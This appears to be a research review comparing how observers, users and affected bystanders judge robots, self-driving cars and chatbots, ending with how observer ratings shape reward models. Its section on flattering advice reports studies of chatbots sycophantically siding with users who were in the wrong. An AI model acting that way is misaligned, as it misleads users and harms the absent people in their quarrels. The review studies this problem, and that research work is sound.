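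People have much less to mispredict about their own reaction when a robot slowly brings a snack to their armchair, which may help explain why comfort ratings for filmed and live robots mostly agreed in the Hertfordshire trials. What happened to women in a job interview is a poor reason to dismiss that result, but the result also seems a poor guide to how people would react to a robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp.

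Interviews are a better guide to what people say they will do about a robot than to what they actually do. A resident may say in an interview that she would complain to the council if a delivery robot forced her into the road. When it happens, she is carrying shopping and the robot has gone, so she walks on. She dislikes the encounter as much as she said she would, but an engineer who planned to learn about bad behaviour from complaints would not hear from her.

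## Approving how a machine treats people and being one of those people

A person could predict exactly how a machine's behaviour would feel and still approve of it only when it affects somebody else. Better footage of the machine wouldn't remove this difference, because the difference comes from what each person stands to lose. Self-driving cars provide the clearest evidence, since a car that has to choose whom to hit sets its passengers' interests against those of the people outside.

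### Cars that people praise and would rather not buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans, paying each person 25 cents. The surveys described a car that cannot stop in time and must either hit pedestrians or kill its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people said that killing one passenger was more moral than killing ten pedestrians. Their median answer for how to program such cars was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

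The third survey asked 259 people to imagine being in the car. Even when they imagined a family member beside them, they rated the sacrifice above the middle of the morality scale. But their median stated likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, to show how moral they thought each program was, how comfortable they would be with other cars using it, and how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other cars, and 33 for likelihood of buying.

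People also didn't want the government to require self-driving cars to minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that the law could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the adoption of cars that would avoid most ordinary crashes.

Each of these people gave both answers about the same car, with the same facts, so the difference did not come from misperception, and both answers can be sensible. Suppose everyone owns a car, each car has the same small probability *e* of having to choose between its one passenger and ten pedestrians, and anyone might be one of the ten. If every car protects its passenger, each person's risk of dying this way is 10*e*. If every car minimises deaths, the risk is only *e*, so everyone has reason to want such cars on the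 road. But whatever other people drive, someone who switches to a protective car lowers her own risk by *e* and adds 10*e* to the combined risk of everyone else. This is the social dilemma in the paper's title, and knowing more about the crash would not resolve it.

The size of the conflict is less certain. The surveys compare a moral judgment with a purchase, so part of the gap could come from asking two different questions, and hypothetical bias could affect the answers about buying. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) also notes that people who imagined riding alone in the third survey still slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and that most cars carry only one person. The conflict may therefore be strongest for families, although the gap in the fourth survey appeared with a single passenger.

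### One crash and three positions

A fairer test is to ask everyone the same question and change only who they imagine being. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) placed 184 people in virtual reality as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Each person saw a car take two possible actions and chose the more acceptable one.

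When the car could either hit two pedestrians or endanger its two occupants by swerving into a parked van, nearly everyone chose the van, including the passengers. When a cliff replaced the van, only about half chose to endanger the occupants, and an observer's odds of choosing the cliff were 5.3 times a passenger's. For example, if 30% of passengers chose it, about 69% of observers would. Pedestrians mostly agreed with the observers. But participants' positions had no significant effect when the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, even though some participants were standing in one of the groups.

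In a second study, 368 people watched simple animations online. When the choice was between harming a car's occupant and harming pedestrians, people in the three positions largely agreed about what a self-driving car should do and disagreed mainly about human drivers. So a personal stake does not always produce a conflict.

Participants in both studies also saw the crash from different viewpoints, which could itself affect their judgments. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, avoided this by showing everyone the same overhead sketch, with their role (pedestrian, passenger or observer) written below it. Across four experiments with 1,390 people, those told they were pedestrians chose to sacrifice the passengers more often than those told they were passengers did.

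The observers seem to have sided with whichever group was larger, whether passengers or pedestrians. When one passenger faced five or ten pedestrians, the observers' answers were close to the pedestrians'. When several passengers faced one pedestrian, the observers in one of the two experiments answered almost exactly as the passengers did.

In one experiment, most "passengers" said they were willing to die to save two or more pedestrians. They might have said so to look good, so Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment using indirect questions, which hide each person's answer. In one version of this method, people see a sensitive statement next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and say only whether they agree with both or neither, or with exactly one. If a share *p* of people were born in those months and a share *s* answer "both or neither", the share who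 agree with the sensitive statement is (*s* + *p* − 1)/(2*p* − 1). With *p* = 1/6 and *s* = 0.3, that gives 80%. The researchers found no sign that a wish to look good explained people's willingness to sacrifice themselves.

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) had the same 128 people in a Danish laboratory judge 28 crashes as an observer, then as a passenger and as a pedestrian. Half had up to a minute for each decision and the others had five seconds.

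| Imagined position | Sacrificed the pedestrians, up to a minute | Sacrificed the pedestrians, five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 43% | 32% |
| Observer | 50% | 39% |
| Passenger | 58% | 55% |

The majority choice changed between the pedestrian and passenger positions, so this is a rank reversal. However, people who switch roles may guess that they are supposed to change their answers. The gap was smaller in an online study of 609 people, each of whom took one position and judged one passenger against one pedestrian. In that study, 23% of "pedestrians" sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 31% of observers and 32% of "passengers".

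Details that should not matter changed people's answers at least as much. In another of the online studies, 18% of participants in the passenger role chose to sacrifice the pedestrian when the picture showed the passenger in the front seat, compared with 45% when the passenger was in the back. The car drove itself in both pictures. Frank and colleagues think people held the passenger in front more responsible.

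None of these participants faced real danger. Someone told "you are the passenger" may feel invited to argue the passenger's case, which would exaggerate the conflict. But real danger could make people more selfish than they expect. These studies show that an imagined stake can change people's judgments, but not how much a real one would.

### The option that the question leaves out

All three studies forced people to choose whom to endanger, as did the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people judged pairs of crashes involving self-driving cars. Its results suggested that people want cars to favour the young over the old and, to a lesser extent, women over men. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the forced-choice format had created some of these preferences.

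About half of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain faced a similar forced choice, and 87.7% of those who had to choose between men and women saved the women. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as killing them indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support was still 92.6% for gender.

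Awad and colleagues also had answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Most of the strong preferences from the crash scenarios also appeared on the sliders, including those for saving more lives and younger people. The most common position for gender was the middle, but users had shown only a weak gender preference in the crashes. Social status was the one clear mismatch, because users had favoured high-status people in the crashes but chose equality on the slider.

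The dispute matters here because equal treatment was also the most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first study when the choice was between passengers and pedestrians. Some of the disagreement between people assigned to those positions may exist only because they had to choose one group over the other. But a preference for equal treatment does not determine which way a car should steer, because staying in lane, minimising deaths and choosing at random all ignore who the victims are yet put different people at risk.

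### Wanting a gentler driver than oneself

Most car journeys don't involve life-and-death choices, but passengers are still affected by ordinary ones, such as how close the car gets to the one in front. Engineers often assume that people want a car to drive the way they drive themselves. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator.

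The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session they rode as passengers while the simulator drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (*p* = 0.012).

They didn't realise this. On each driving task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. Guessing at random among four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so they recognised their own driving better than chance, but not reliably.

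The result is tentative because there were so few students. The test also treated each student's answers on several tasks as if they came from different people, which probably makes the *p*-value too small. The preference for more defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another task, several students had left more room than the defensive car did, and one of them, riding in a car that copied their own driving, complained that it left too much room.

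Still, this gap differs from the one in the surveys about crashes. Someone who asks for a car that drives "like me" has misjudged her own driving, and riding in both styles could correct the mistake. In the crash surveys, people who want other people's cars to sacrifice their passengers, but don't want this of their own car, have made no mistake that a test ride could correct.

### People who never ordered anything

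Most people who encounter a driverless taxi are outside it. According to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), more than nine in ten American adults have never ridden in one.

One survey in the San Francisco Bay Area, where driverless taxis are common, compared 376 passengers with 435 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had not ridden in one. Among the passengers, 82% trusted the cars to be safe, compared with between 43% and 45% of the others. Being outside the car may not have caused this gap, because people who already trust driverless taxis are more likely to ride in them. Only a survey that followed the same people before and after their first ride could separate the two explanations.

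Opinion also varies between cities. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll by a San Francisco advocacy group, found that two-thirds of voters supported self-driving cars and that strong opposition had fallen from 35% to 16%. In Los Angeles County, a USC Schaeffer Center survey found that only 9% of residents considered self-driving cars safe from accidents, while 27% considered private cars safe. These figures don't measure how pedestrians feel when a self-driving car turns across their path.

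Delivery robots share the pavement with people who get nothing from the delivery. In Chicago, an alderman asked residents of the 1st Ward whether two companies should expand their robots' routes further into the area. 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026) reports that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed, and the alderman blocked the expansion. About 500 people answered, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*, so several hundred residents strongly objected. The percentage probably overstates opposition in the ward as a whole, because respondents chose to fill in an online form after a contentious public meeting.

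The two sides in Chicago also compare the robots with different things. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, a representative of Serve Robotics, one of the companies, says that a robot carries 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy. That is a good argument if the alternative is delivery by car. But a pedestrian compares the robot with a pavement that used to have no vehicles on it. After robots crashed into two bus shelters within a week, a campaigner for pedestrians told Government Technology that the problem "didn't exist before". An observer could side with either, depending on which comparison he had in mind.

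Disabled people may have the most to lose, since a robot that others step round can block a wheelchair. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) notes that concerns about access have led to calls for disabled people to help design the robots. In Britain, Living Streets' *My pavements are not for sale*, a campaign against the robots, reports that four in five people think they could cause problems for blind and disabled pedestrians, while half would keep them off the pavement. At least three in ten people therefore foresee such problems without saying that the robots should be banned, and most of them are presumably thinking of problems that other people would have.

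### Whose preference should count

If users, bystanders and observers can all answer honestly and still disagree, a designer has to decide whose answer to follow. One view is that it should be the answer of the people who bear the consequences, because they know how the behaviour harms them, while an observer who gets it wrong loses nothing. Bystanders have a further claim because they never agreed to take part. Kallioinen and colleagues report that a German government ethics commission took a similar position in its guidelines for automated driving, which say that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

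The rival view is that affected people are biased because they have a stake in the outcome. Passengers lean towards saving passengers and pedestrians towards saving pedestrians, so following the preferences of those affected may just mean following whichever group is larger or more vocal. Adam Smith thought we should judge conduct as an impartial spectator would. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a more exact version, in which you choose as if you had an equal chance of being anyone involved.

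The surveys about crashes support part of each view. People favoured their own position, but often not enough to outweigh several other lives. Observers can be impartial and still unsure what to think. They had no imagined stake, but time pressure changed their answers too, and they were among the least confident in their judgments in Kallioinen and colleagues' choice between children and adults.

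A less dramatic case tests both views better. Suppose a delivery robot can save its user a minute by driving straight towards five pedestrians, who all have to step aside. If all six people vote in their own interest, the robot loses five to one. It would lose by the same margin even if stepping aside took a second and the user was waiting for urgent medicine, because a vote ignores how much each person gains or loses.

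An impartial observer can do better by adding up the time. If each pedestrian loses three seconds, the total loss is 15 seconds against a gain of 60. In Harsanyi's version, an observer with an equal chance of being any of the six people would gain 7.5 seconds on average and should approve. That changes if each pedestrian loses more than 12 seconds, but the observer is badly placed to know how long the delays are. A blind pedestrian may stop until she is sure the machine has gone, and a wheelchair user may have to go back to the last dropped kerb. Either delay alone could exceed the minute gained, even without counting the fright.

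The total also doesn't show who gains time and who loses it. *Reported pedestrian and bicyclist comfort with sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions* (2025) surveyed a college population that had experience with both robot food deliveries and sharing paths with the robots. On such a campus, a student who steps aside for a robot one day may save time by ordering a delivery the next, so everyone could gain time overall. But where few residents order deliveries, pedestrians give way every day to save time for other people. Someone watching a clip of one encounter couldn't tell which of these situations it showed.

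Pedestrians should say how much stepping aside burdens them, because an observer can only guess, and someone with no stake should weigh their answers against the user's one-minute delay. Even if the delay outweighs the burden in total, that shouldn't be enough to justify forcing a wheelchair user into the road to deliver a dinner one minute sooner.

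## Ratings of chatbots and AI agents by annotators, users and third parties

A chatbot can't block a pavement, but it can affect people who never use it. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister over who should look after their father. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot and sends her sister the message it drafts. Three people could now judge the chatbot. An annotator, which is the usual name for a remote rater of text, could read the conversation and score it. The woman is the user, who took part in it. Her sister is a third party, who saw none of the conversation but has to live with what follows. (Papers on chatbots often call the annotator a third party, but here the term means someone affected.)

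Annotators and users read the same words on similar screens, so medium and viewpoint hardly differ. If their ratings differ, the more likely reasons are that they have different roles, that the user has more at stake, and that the user knows more about her own life.

### Reading a conversation and having it

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers almost always had outsiders score finished text and ignored the experience of the person using the model. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used four language models, all now obsolete, for tasks such as crosswords and summaries. The models that scored best in tests without users did not always perform best when people used them. In some cases, users and outsiders also judged the models differently.

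*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared users' and annotators' ratings of the same conversations. In an earlier project, people had acted out happy or unhappy situations with four chatbots and rated each one afterwards. For the new study, three annotators read each of these 1,920 conversations and answered the same questions. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) used the more recent models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Users either described an emotional experience of their own or asked about a topic such as the piano. Three annotators then rated 96 of the conversations as if they were the user.

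| Study | What people rated | Conversations | Correlation between annotators and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svikhnushina and Pu | Quality, acted situations | 1,920 | 0.32 |
| Numaya and colleagues | Preference, emotional talk | 50 | 0.14 |
| Numaya and colleagues | Preference, factual talk | 46 | 0.35 |

Factual talk seems easier for outsiders to judge than emotional talk, but the samples are too small to be sure. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about −0.14 to 0.40 for emotional talk and from 0.07 to 0.58 for factual talk.

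In one of Numaya and colleagues' examples, a user described how they had prepared their tax return, and the chatbot twice guessed wrongly what had happened. The user gave it 2 out of 5 for matching their style of talking, while the annotators' average was 4.33. The researchers suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the chatbot's casual tone, which the annotators missed, noticing only that the two ended up sounding alike.

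Developers usually want to know which chatbot is better, so agreement about averages matters more to them than agreement about single conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu report a correlation of 0.97 between annotators' and users' average ratings of the chatbots, but the rank correlation was only 0.61 (*p* = 0.11). An ordinary correlation can be close to 1 if one chatbot is far from the rest and everybody notices, even when people disagree about the order of the others. That seems to have happened, because the annotators' ratings reliably distinguished only one chatbot. A developer could have used these ratings to identify that chatbot, but not to choose between two similar ones. The annotators also missed a difference between happy and unhappy situations that was clear in the users' ratings.

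### How much of the gap is noise

The annotators barely agreed with each other, so noise probably explains part of the gap between their ratings and users' ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Svikhnushina and Pu's annotators reached 0.11 for overall quality. If that is the reliability *r* of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*), or 0.27. The correlation between that average and users' ratings could then be no higher than √0.27, or 0.52, even if annotators and users had the same underlying opinion. The observed correlation of 0.32 is less weak relative to that maximum than relative to 1. For Numaya and colleagues, whose annotators agreed at below 0.25, the maximum is at most about 0.71.

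So more annotators per conversation would help, but the users' opinions were also easier to infer than the annotators' ratings suggested. When Svikhnushina and Pu gave GPT-4 the same conversations, with detailed instructions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.32 for the annotators. The conversations must have contained clues that the paid annotators overlooked or didn't try to find.

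Language models also found more emotions than people did in Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, which involved no chatbot users. The researchers asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had strangers and five language models label the same posts. On average across the emotions, the models found 50% of those the posters had reported. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the poster found 29%, and less similar strangers found 24%. But the models and the similar strangers were right about equally often when they named an emotion, with only about 38% of their labels correct.

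Agreement among model judges is not a good reason to trust them. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human and model judges compared replies on behalf of a particular user. Excluding ties, models agreed with each other 92% of the time, while people agreed with each other 58% of the time and with the models 59%. The paper calls these results noisy and notes that annotators had to judge for someone whose preferences they might not share.

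Judges can also agree because they all lack the same information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for a user, with a language model playing the user. Two human annotators agreed more with a model judging from outside than with the simulated user, but the simulated user, which had the full description of what the person needed, was better at telling successful results from failures. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), outside scores and simulated users' outcomes ranked assistants similarly (rank correlation 0.857), though this is encouraging evidence about real users only if the simulated ones behave like them.

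Annotators agree more on some qualities than others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had 124 people read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Ratings averaged across about five annotators had a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction, 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the service rose and fell together, as if annotators had formed one overall impression and based each rating on it. The people who wanted a film gave no ratings, so the study can't show whether that impression was right. People who observed the robot Pepper agreed with each other much more, but still judged participants' satisfaction poorly.

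### Judging whether someone feels comforted

A comforting reply has to suit the user, but annotators know the user's troubles only from a few lines. In the emotional conversations that Numaya and colleagues studied, users' and annotators' ratings of the chatbot's empathy correlated at 0.27, which fell just short of statistical significance.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses part of the dataset from an earlier study. In that study, 501 people recorded an account of a difficult personal situation, received a written reply from a stranger or from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and rated how heard it made them feel. Later, 1,449 annotators rated how much each reply would make the recipient feel understood, cared for and so on. The 2025 paper used only the human replies and scored each one by its average annotator rating. A model that matches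 these scores predicts what annotators think is comforting, which may not be what comforted the recipient.

*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent direct test with a current model. It evaluates Carebot, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 25 who look after a sick relative or friend. Carebot is a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained further on 9,500 artificial conversations, which another model, GLM 5.2, wrote using real interviews as examples. Expert reviewers, who did not know which version had written which reply, clearly preferred Carebot to the original and called it warmer. GLM 5.2 also preferred Carebot in 39 of the 46 pairs where it gave a consistent answer, but it may have preferred replies in its own style, since it had written the training conversations. A second model preferred each version 14 times.

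The researchers then gave 45 young people the original model and another 45 Carebot, to talk to about their own concerns.

| Users' answer | Original model | Carebot |
|---|---|---|
| Too practical | 13% | 49% |
| About right | 40% | 29% |
| Too emotional | 47% | 22% |
| Average overall rating out of 10 | 7.44 | 7.38 |

The experts preferred the other version to the original, but users gave both almost the same overall rating, so the ranking did not reverse. Most people in each group wanted a different balance of sympathy and advice, but the groups wanted opposite changes. Nobody had asked the experts or the model judges about that balance.

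The comparison has weaknesses. The experts judged single replies to other people's messages, while the users judged whole conversations. Garg and colleagues also assigned the two versions by time slot instead of at random. About seven in ten users of the original had caring duties, compared with about half of Carebot's users. People who are not caring for anyone may have little use for practical caregiving advice, which could explain part of the difference.

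Users with a stake in a reply can notice problems that an annotator might miss. The study's participants were in India, but one user reported that the original model had answered a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with helplines for the United States and Canada. An annotator checking whether the reply offered a helpline might well have approved it.

However, users are not always the better judges of empathy. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used Google's Gemini model to rate the empathy of exercise-coaching chatbots. It concludes that users benefited from more empathy even though they may have struggled to tell the levels apart. If so, users' ratings could fail to reflect empathy that helped them.

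### Flattering advice about a quarrel

In the cases so far, the user's opinion is about something that mainly affects the user, but when a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person has as much to lose. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its users too much.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often language models side with users whom other people judge to be in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the strangers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The 11 models they tested sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

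They then had 800 people recall a real quarrel of their own and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both chatbots were GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the flattering one to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower users' answers on seven-point scales were with the flattering chatbot.

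| Users' answer | Difference with flattery | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| I am willing to repair things | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| The replies were good | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| I would use this chatbot again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

Willingness to repair things meant being ready to apologise, improve the situation or change one's own behaviour. Based on a calculation from the intervals, flattery lowered this willingness by about a quarter of a standard deviation and raised the rating of the replies by about a third of a standard deviation. These effects are modest, but they followed a single conversation.

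The users knew what they liked, but their ratings don't account for the other person in the quarrel because the question "How good was this reply?" doesn't mention that person. A company that chose between these two chatbots by asking users would choose the one that left users less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, so it is less clear how much of the effect is due to flattery. The critical chatbot may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no chatbot at all. The researchers did not include a neutral version, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral chatbot, which presents several perspectives without taking sides. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately asked for ambiguous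 quarrels, so some users were probably in the right, and the critical chatbot would have urged them to give way anyway.

The other people in the quarrels were not asked for their views. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' comments about ChatGPT, including one about people who cut themselves off from friends who were trying to help, because the chatbot kept validating them. Other users said its validation had really helped them. Both kinds of comment come from users, and the friends might describe what happened differently.

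### When an observer would do better

The strangers on Reddit, who had no stake in the quarrels, found fault where the models often found none. But two more of Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that having no stake isn't enough to keep people from preferring flattery. In these, 1,605 people read about a quarrel they had no part in, imagined being the person who had behaved badly, and rated a reply. They too rated flattering replies higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

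The Reddit strangers were judging the quarrel, while these readers were imagining themselves on one side of it. Numaya and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both told annotators to answer as if they were the user. That instruction is sensible for predicting what users will like, but it probably also gives annotators the user's bias against whoever is absent.

Asking annotators for a general opinion may not work either. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found that when lay people rated how helpful or desirable a supportive reply was, their ratings did not necessarily reflect what the reply did. For example, they had difficulty spotting when it endorsed something. A narrower question might be more useful. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and an annotator can check whether a reply does either without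 knowing who was right.

Even so, the annotator hears only one side. If the woman leaves out that her sister has already cared for their father for two years, an impartial reader may approve of quite unfair advice. The Reddit strangers also heard only one side, although in the posts the researchers selected, the writers came off badly in their own accounts.

### The person who receives the message

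Flattering one person in a quarrel can change the message the other receives. The people who imagined a quarrel also wrote to their opponent, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

An AI agent that writes, negotiates or schedules for its user deals with third parties directly. Suppose an agent asks a colleague to move a meeting to eight in the morning, and she agrees. The user is pleased, and an annotator who reads the emails sees a polite exchange. But the colleague now has to find someone to take her children to school, which she didn't mention because she didn't want to seem difficult.

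Translation software is a simple case of a machine speaking for one person to another, and researchers have tested it with recipients as well as senders. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), English speakers read out scripted requests, such as a question for a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated each request into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers then answered questions about what the message meant. The senders, who couldn't read the translation, rated its usability before and after learning how well the recipient had understood it. Their average ratings on a five-point scale fell by between 0.19 and 0.40, depending on the group of speakers. Native Hindi speakers lowered their ratings most, from 3.76 to 3.35.

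So these users were too generous when they could judge only their own side of the exchange. The recipients' answers corrected this, but only on whether the message was clear. Nobody asked the recipients whether the message seemed rude or pushy, and they had no reason to mind if it did, because everyone was following a script. The chatbot studies described above did not include recipients.

In the same experiment, about a fifth of the senders dropped out before rating their translations, and Attanasio and colleagues recruited other people to rate them instead. These replacements had not taken part, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the original senders'. That doesn't prove the two groups are equivalent, but the result makes sense because someone who has read out a stranger's request knows little more about it than someone who hasn't, and has no more at stake.

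AI companies' rules can protect third parties in ways that users' ratings don't. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models says that Claude should care about the wellbeing of people it isn't working for and that, in a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. To check whether a model follows this rule, a company would need to ask the other side, or at least have someone read the exchange from their point of view.

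Recipients' ratings would also need careful interpretation, because a seller may resent an agent for bargaining well or for lying about a rival offer. Either would lower a satisfaction score, although hard bargaining, unlike lying, usually isn't a fair complaint.

### Which findings about robots apply to text

The effects of role probably carry over. People who were drawing a koala valued a robot's politeness less than people watching them did, and young carers judged Carebot by whether it suited their own problems, which the experts could not do. Outsiders are also poor at guessing a participant's experience in both settings. In *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025), people watched videos of others using a robot and predicted their questionnaire answers. Even after studying two participants' videos and answers, they matched the exact answer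 on a seven-point scale about 23% of the time. When the answers were grouped into three categories, they were right 64% of the time.

Having a personal stake should also affect how people rate chatbots, perhaps in a more troubling way than with cars. People who said they would buy a car that protects its passenger knew that pedestrians could die as a result. Users of the flattering chatbot often described it as objective or fair, so they may not have realised that it was favouring them over other people.

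Findings about physical closeness do not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot has no body that could touch or hit a user. People were more disturbed when a virtual robot passed close to them, but that effect has no obvious counterpart in text. Neither does the difference between seeing a robot from the pavement and from the ceiling. Users and annotators read the same words, though a user may be frightened and reading late at night, and an annotator may be in the middle of a batch of fifty.

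## How observers' ratings shape what a trained agent does

Developers usually fit a reward model to people's ratings, then train the agent to score well on it. A difference between observers' and affected people's preferences therefore matters only if it changes those scores. Some differences disappear in this process, while others determine how the agent behaves.

### From clips to behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a version of this process that researchers still follow. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A contractor read one or two sentences about the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractor could pick the better clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers left the pair out. Each answer usually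 took three to five seconds.

The reward model, a neural network, learned to predict these answers by giving each moment of behaviour a score. Meanwhile, the agent changed its behaviour to get higher scores, and people compared new clips of its latest attempts. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did, which makes the method affordable. The reward model scored everything else, so whatever it had learned from the contractors also shaped behaviour that nobody had looked at.

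Researchers now apply the method used to train a simulated backflip, which affects nobody, to machines that do affect people. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators compare two drives by a self-driving car and choose the one whose actions are more ethically appropriate. They are observers because they are neither riding in the car nor crossing the road in front of it.

### What cancels out and what the agent learns

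Both papers connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It is still the common choice for this kind of training, according to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026). The formula is

*P* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Here *P* is the probability that a rater chooses clip A over clip B, *a* and *b* are the total rewards for clips A and B, and exp(*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power *x*. If the totals are equal, the rater chooses A half the time. If A's total is higher by 1, the rater chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities match the raters' answers as closely as possible.

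Only the difference between *a* and *b* affects the probability, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. If the invented observers' ratings of 5.8 for a close pass and 5.0 for a wide pass are also the rewards behind their choices, they would choose the close pass 69% of the time. Pedestrians who rated both passes 1.2 points lower would choose it just as often, so the reward model would learn the same thing from either group.

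The other invented pedestrians rated the close pass 5.0 and the wide one 5.8, and would choose the close pass only 31% of the time. The observers rated the close pass 0.8 points higher than these pedestrians did, and the wide one 0.8 points lower. Both errors favor the close pass. The reward model can't distinguish them from a real liking for close passes, so the robot learns to pass close.

Adding the same amount to every reward can change what an agent learns to do, even though it makes no difference when raters compare clips of the same length. The agent collects reward at every moment, so if the reward model gives a small bonus for each second of a trip, a robot can collect more by taking longer. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the rewards to average zero because the comparisons did not determine their overall level.

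Even when observers and affected people rank the options in the same order, robots trained on their preferences can behave differently, because engineers often combine the learned reward with other goals. Suppose 60% of observers and 90% of pedestrians prefer the wide pass. Solving the formula for the difference in reward gives the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), which is 0.4 for the observers and 2.2 for the pedestrians. If swinging wide reduces the robot's reward for speed by 1 point, a robot trained on the observers' preferences will pass close, while one trained on the pedestrians' preferences will swing wide.

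Training can also turn a narrow majority into a fixed rule. In the Danish laboratory study of crashes, people with up to a minute to decide sacrificed the pedestrians 58% of the time when they imagined being passengers and 43% when they imagined being pedestrians. If all those crashes were alike, sacrificing the pedestrians would score 0.32 points more than the alternative in the first case and 0.28 points less in the second. An agent that maximises its score takes the higher-scoring option every time, so a car trained on the imagined passengers' choices would always sacrifice the pedestrians and one trained on the imagined pedestrians' choices never would, even though the two sets of choices differed by only 15 percentage points.

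Researchers usually allow for random mistakes by raters, but not systematic ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which accounts for someone who presses the wrong button but not for someone who consistently underestimates how close a robot came. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for this kind of training, also leaves out systematic bias and acknowledges that this could lead to wrong conclusions about what people prefer.

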